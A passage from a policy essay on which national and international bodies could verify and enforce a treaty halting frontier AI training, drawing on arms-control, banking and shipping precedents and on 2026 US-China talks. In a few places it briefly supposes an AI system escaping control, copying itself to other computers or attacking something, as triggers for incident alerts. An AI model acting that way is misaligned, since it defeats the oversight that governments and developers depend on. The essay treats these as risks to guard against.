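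Independence from national politics may matter even more. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that in September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the UK institute until US agencies finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. If a treaty gave an international secretariat the right to see the models, the same request would breach the treaty, and other parties could respond before the secretariat lost 17 days of evidence.

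Politics would still affect an international staff. Governments would argue about how many posts their nationals got, and some would send people who reported home, as UNSCOM's history suggests. Recruits on the secretariat's own payroll would have less reason to report home than staff on loan from governments.

### The case against absorption

Governments would probably keep their best people rather than send them to an international secretariat. An institute's director won't volunteer the few staff members the institute most depends on. Institutes also bring prestige and jobs to the cities that host them. Wählisch reports that Munich, Berlin, Darmstadt and Saarbrücken were all competing in September to host Germany's institute, and the winning city would not want the staff to move abroad.

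Small states would have more to lose if their staff moved to the secretariat. If it hired ten evaluators from South Korea's planned staff of about 30, the Korean institute would lose a third of its people, perhaps including its only specialists in some subjects. The government could then neither check the secretariat's findings nor easily rebuild the institute if the treaty collapsed. Britain had a mild version of this problem when it left Euratom, because it had several years' warning and a large nuclear industry to recruit from. Its nuclear regulator still had to recruit and train safeguards inspectors and set up a new accounting system before it could take over safeguards from Euratom at the end of 2020.

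Absorbing all the institutes would also remove the independent laboratories that might catch the secretariat's mistakes. The IAEA and ABACC accept some duplication for this reason. The secretariat should therefore hire enough evaluators to do its own work and leave the rest at the institutes.

Even a strong international body needs national officials to force entry into buildings and prosecute people. If a bank refuses to admit the ECB's inspectors, national authorities have to help them get in, and in some countries a court must first give permission. The ECB can fine a bank but can't send a banker to prison. A halt secretariat likewise couldn't imprison an engineer it found running an illegal training job, and it could hardly force its way into an American or Chinese data centre.

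The jobs left to national authorities can also turn out to be the important ones. In February 2018 the US Treasury accused ABLV, a Latvian bank, of large-scale money laundering, and the bank failed within two weeks. The ECB directly supervised the bank's finances but had no power to investigate money laundering, which was still Latvia's job. An AI secretariat could likewise read every meter at a registered data centre and still depend on the local police to find chips that had been secretly removed.

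## How the institutes could be bypassed

Governments could sign a halt treaty without giving their institutes a role in it. The United States already makes many important decisions about AI without its testing centre. In the autumn of 2026, the White House began working more closely with the centre's officials and set up a new body of its own, while the Treasury opened talks with China on AI risks. Export-control officials, intelligence agencies and nuclear laboratories have tools that no institute has, though they would still need people who understand the models.

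### The White House takes charge

CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press article that ABC News published on 8 November. The article relies on two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. CAISSI is still formally part of the Commerce Department. An informal arrangement like this leaves no order or statute for Congress or a foreign government to read.

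The centre, which had had three heads since April, was in a poor position to resist. Officials pushed out Collin Burns in less than a week because he had worked at Anthropic, which was in dispute with the administration, according to American press reports summarised by Сизов (2026) in *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*. Chris Fall, who ran the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term, resigned in July after three months and gave no public reason. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, then became acting director as well, according to Bennet (2026) in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*.

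Burns's removal is a bad sign for a halt. Most people who can test the strongest models learned how at a few companies, so a rule against hiring former employees of a company that is out of favor would exclude many of the best candidates. Other states would also hesitate to trust an authority whose director could lose the job over the president's quarrel with one developer.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Nobody has shown that this has happened. But outsiders would notice it by comparing the centre's assessments of particular models with their own tests, and the centre no longer publishes those assessments.

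Trump announced a separate body, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October, after meeting the leaders of the largest American AI companies. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* also carried a report that he would probably make Jay Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, his AI czar. In September the president had asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. The administration has not said how it will check that the companies comply.

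The White House has described the force's remit only in general terms. Asked about CAISSI in November, it did not answer the specific questions about the centre. It replied that Trump had formally established the force, had asked his science and technology advisers for a report on risks, and would ensure "continued U.S. leadership". If the statement is a fair guide, the force is meant to keep the United States ahead while the advisers study the risks. A president who agreed to a halt would have to rewrite that mission, but he could do so quickly, and he would then have an office close at hand that could instruct several departments.

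ABC News reports that some people think working closer to the president could bring CAISSI prominence and perhaps money. The British institute's history supports this view. It began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million to spend and a chairman who reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. The taskforce had no legal powers, so the prime minister's interest probably helped it gain access to the companies.

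The British taskforce, however, reported to the prime minister openly and published accounts of its work. It also had no treaty to apply. Under a halt, reporting directly to the president would help an institute get an illegal training run stopped quickly, but it would also let the president excuse a favoured company before anyone outside had heard of the run. International inspectors with their own meters in the building would notice the run, so direct reporting is much safer with them than without them.

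### Washington and Beijing deal directly

The first official American-Chinese talks on AI under the present arrangement took place within trade negotiations. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026), the US trade representative also took part, and the talks mainly concerned a tariff truce that was about to expire. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry later said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue there, "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism".

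President Xi Jinping then visited Washington, and the two governments agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to discuss risks and benefits, which would meet again by November, and a communication channel for serious AI incidents. According to the White House, both sides also agreed to call AI "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). That would bring the confusion over the American definition into the bilateral talks too.

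China's statement confirmed the channel and the dialogue. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that the visit produced no major breakthroughs, although some analysts valued the working groups it created. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. CAISSI does this work, so its staff would be an obvious choice to brief the Chinese side. But the officials who have spoken for the dialogue come from the Treasury and China's economic ministries. A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but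 Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The main result on AI that Bessent announced afterwards was an agreement that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). This is useful but has little to do with a halt, since it limits how armies use AI and leaves companies free to build more powerful systems. It would also be hard to verify, because the same software can run with or without a person approving its choices.

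At the Shenzhen summit, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the chip disputes as unresolved.

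All this shows which officials would probably negotiate a halt treaty if the leaders changed their minds, though it is far from a treaty itself. The same officials also bargain over soybeans, coal and rare earths. That could help, because a government can offer tariff cuts in return for inspections, but it could also make the inspections depend on the rest of the bargain. The present trade truce ends on 10 January 2027, and a halt could not last if either side suspended it whenever they had a tariff dispute.

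### A precedent from the missile treaties

Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a whole class of missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other, without an international inspectorate. The month after the signing, the Pentagon set up an agency to send American inspectors abroad and escort Soviet ones at home. The treaty let each side keep up to 30 inspectors permanently at the gate of one of the other's missile factories, in Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, to check what left the site.

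In September 1987, three months before signing the missile treaty, the two governments agreed to connect special centres in Washington and Moscow, at first to warn each other of missile launches and prevent misunderstandings. When the treaty took effect in 1988, the same centres carried its declarations and inspection notices.

The AI incident channel could develop in the same way. At first, each government would use it to warn the other about an AI system that had escaped or attacked something. Under a halt, it could also carry chip registers, requests for inspections and explanations of suspicious training runs. The US State Department ran the American missile centre, so a diplomat or a Treasury official could run the AI channel and call a specialist for technical messages.

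Scale is a difficulty. Thirty people are enough to watch a factory gate, but CAISSI employs only about thirty in total. Two countries with dozens of large data centres each would need a new agency of several hundred people, as the Pentagon did. It would probably hire engineers, linguists and retired officers, with only a few staff coming from an AI institute.

A purely bilateral halt would not cover the computing power that companies can rent in places such as the Gulf, Malaysia or Norway, whereas American and Soviet missiles belonged to two armies. Washington could control much of this computing power through the American firms that supply the chips and operate the data centres. For the rest, the two powers would have to persuade each host country to set up a national authority, and that country's institute, if it had one, might then have a role.

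### China's possible authorities

The China AI Safety and Development Association is the Chinese body that most resembles an institute. It started in February 2025, around the time of the AI summit in Paris, and brings together existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Senior scientists and former diplomats helped to found it, and it presents China's views on AI safety abroad, which makes it a natural partner for the Network.

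The coalition is a weak candidate for a national implementing authority because it has no power to inspect or punish companies. Some of its members could become designated laboratories. The Shanghai laboratory builds models and studies their safety, so its staff have the experience, but an inspectorate could not let it test its own models.

Chinese ministries already have powers that most of the Network's members lack. Since 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China has required companies to pass a security assessment before they offer certain generative AI services to the public, and hundreds of services have completed it. The rules don't cover models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public. A halt would therefore need new rules for training, as it would in Europe.

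The industry ministry may be a better choice for chips. It regulates telecommunications and licenses commercial data centres. It also houses China's national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, so its officials have spent years collecting declarations from companies and receiving foreign inspectors. The Commerce Ministry could stay in charge of talks with Washington. China could divide the work among these three bodies without creating an institute, though they would still depend on the universities and laboratories for technical advice.

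China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. Because it would be an international body, it could not serve as China's national authority. It might serve as a treaty secretariat, but the United States would be unlikely to let a body founded and hosted by China inspect American companies. A new organisation in a neutral city would have a better chance of being accepted.

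### Agencies that already have the tools

A government that needed to move quickly would turn to officials who can already act. In the United States, the export-control bureau would most likely handle the work on chips. Its budget was about $190 million in 2024, nearly twenty times CAISI's. It has agents who can make arrests, and it sends officers abroad to check that buyers are using American goods where and how they said they would. Those checks are much like the chip inspections a halt treaty would require.

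The bureau's reach also extends to rented computing. AsiaOne reports that the Commerce Department's November restrictions cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent capacity. But the bureau has no clear power over Americans training a model in America, where its power would matter most to a halt. It also can't trace chips that China makes for itself. Bessent said that Chinese firms had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chip they may buy under licence, because they were trying to build their own. He thought they were probably many years behind. As they catch up, American sales records will cover a shrinking share of the chips in China.

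Intelligence agencies can look for hidden data centres and listen to the people who run them. Arms control has relied on such agencies before, as when the United States and the Soviet Union, under their 1972 missile agreements, counted each other's launchers by satellite and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. Satellite images can reveal a large building with its own power station, but not whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model, so agencies would depend on informants and intercepted messages. They rarely want to share that kind of evidence, so other parties would have to decide whether to believe an accusation without seeing the evidence for it.

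The White House has also shown that it can bypass these security bodies when setting up a programme on AI-related cyber risks. In July it launched "Gold Eagle", a clearing house for information about software vulnerabilities. The Commerce Department and the Department of Homeland Security take part, but Сизов notes that the White House did not name the testing centre as a participant.

Nuclear weapons laboratories already have secure buildings and large staffs with security clearances, which are the hardest things for an AI institute to get. Los Alamos alone employs more than 15,000 people. In 2024 the US National Nuclear Security Administration began testing Anthropic's models for knowledge useful to bomb makers, which few outsiders can judge because the correct answers are secret. Livermore already analyses samples for chemical weapons inspectors. However, its El Capitan supercomputer has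 more than 40,000 processors of a kind that can also train AI models, so a halt treaty would cover it. Livermore could hardly inspect itself, and neither it nor the energy department would welcome limits on a computer they use to maintain nuclear warheads.

| Body | What it could do early in a halt | What would hold it back |
|---|---|---|
| Export-control bureau | Trace chips and check where buyers keep them | No clear power over training at home; no records of chips made in China |
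| Intelligence agencies | Search for secret data centres | Evidence they can't show to other states |
| Nuclear laboratories | Run classified tests and store sensitive models | They operate large AI-capable computers themselves |
| Private evaluators | Test models and review companies' safety claims | They depend on the companies' consent |

### Private evaluators

Private groups also check the leading developers. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, publishes reviews of the safety claims that companies, including Anthropic, make about their own models. A government that distrusted its institute, or had none, might well hire such a group.

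Private bodies can hold real authority if the law gives it to them. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called in July for an independent standards body for advanced AI, modelled on FINRA, according to Сизов. FINRA is a private organisation that American stockbrokers must join. It writes rules, examines firms, and can fine brokers or expel them from the business. A government commission supervises it.

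Treaties rely on private inspectors too. The main convention on safety at sea lets governments authorize private classification societies to survey ships and issue safety certificates. These societies have offices in ports around the world, which a small country could not afford. But the shipowner usually chooses the society and pays it. In 1999 the tanker *Erika* broke up off Brittany with a valid certificate, and French courts later convicted the Italian society that had issued it.

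A halt authority could avoid that problem by choosing the evaluator itself and paying it from public funds, but it would still have to give the evaluator a legal right to enter facilities and see the models. Evaluations in rival countries would be harder to arrange. China would object to a Californian non-profit in its data centres as much as to an American official, and might suspect the non-profit of working for the American government.

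### Who would still need the institutes' people

All these routes would still need somebody who understands the evidence. The head of the export-control bureau told Congress in July that analysing the models was CAISI's job, not the bureau's. If Beijing alerted the Treasury that a model had copied itself to other computers, the Treasury would likewise need someone who could tell within an hour whether the claim made sense.

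Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) write in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, that most regulators can't hire enough technical staff to match the AI companies. They add that outside the companies, only "a handful of AI security institutes" can verify much about how the models behave.

This protects the institutes' staff better than it protects the institutes. Keeping three AI specialists on duty around the clock takes about 15 people. A White House office could get them by transferring half of CAISSI's staff, but the centre could then do little testing of its own. The request to report informally may already be a mild form of this.

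A halt would also create a new supply of experts, because it would make the current work of many technical staff at the top companies illegal. A new agency could hire some of them within months. They would know the models better than any official does, but they would need to sell their shares and stay out of cases involving their former employers.

The shortage therefore matters most in the first weeks, when only the institutes, the companies and a few private groups would have working tests, secure computers and people used to handling an unreleased model. The institutes have also agreed with other countries on how to measure models and report results, so their findings are in a form that foreigners can check. Security agencies can't easily copy this advantage. A government could ask its intelligence service if it only wanted to know the truth for itself, but to convince other parties it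 would need something closer to an institute's report.

### A crisis, and Britain's year in the chair

Wilkinson and colleagues expect rapid cooperation only after a disaster. They think China can't accept giving outsiders access to its models' weights and training methods, and the United States sees no reason to bind its industry by treaty. A failure of the financial system, or an AI system that escaped control, could briefly change both governments' calculations.

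Wilkinson and colleagues draw on several earlier crises. The nuclear accident at Chernobyl in April 1986 led to international agreements that the Cold War had blocked. Five months later, states adopted a convention on early warning of nuclear accidents with the help of the IAEA, which had existed since 1957. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments created the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, and tightened the rules on banks' capital. The WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 strengthened national cyber agencies. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude from the cases they study that governments respond best when they can use existing institutions, expertise and monitoring systems.

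For this reason they want governments to give the institutes formal crisis duties, the money to carry them out, and preset conditions that trigger emergency powers. They also recommend drafting treaties in advance and setting up direct lines of communication between experts. A halt would need all of these measures.

The history supports the institutes less clearly than the recommendation suggests. Existing bodies do well in a crisis, but they include export-control bureaus and intelligence agencies as well as the institutes. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that authority tends to concentrate in a few hands when time is short. That happened in the June 2026 shutdown, when a cabinet secretary used export law already available to him and the testing centre played at most a small part. An institute with no duties written down before a crisis would probably be bypassed in the same way.

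Britain's National Cyber Security Centre suggests how an institute might avoid being bypassed. It belongs to GCHQ, so it can draw on secret intelligence, but it has its own name, publishes advice and works with companies every day. An AI institute could be set up the same way. Other states would trust it somewhat less, however, because they would suspect that whatever they showed its staff would reach the intelligence services.

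The first agreement after Chernobyl, the 1986 convention, requires states to report nuclear accidents but not to close any reactors. The American-Chinese incident channel is similarly limited to reporting. A halt would require far more of governments, so even a severe shock might lead only to better warnings unless a stricter agreement had already been drafted.

Governments could prepare an agreement through the G20, which includes both the United States and China. Britain takes over the G20 presidency after the Miami summit in December 2026. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain can use the position to lead on global guardrails against losing control of AI, but needs American and Chinese support. After Trump's remarks in Shenzhen, a binding agreement in 2027 looks unlikely without a shock.

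Britain hosted something similar in April 2009, when G20 leaders meeting in London turned the Financial Stability Forum, a ten-year-old club of finance officials from mostly rich countries, into the Financial Stability Board. They gave it a stronger mandate and brought in all the G20 members, including China as a full member. The board kept the forum's working methods. The prime minister could propose the same for the Network, starting by inviting Chinese evaluators to join its next round of tests on open-weight models. That would need no treaty, and specialists on both sides would begin to get to know each other before their governments had to rely on them.
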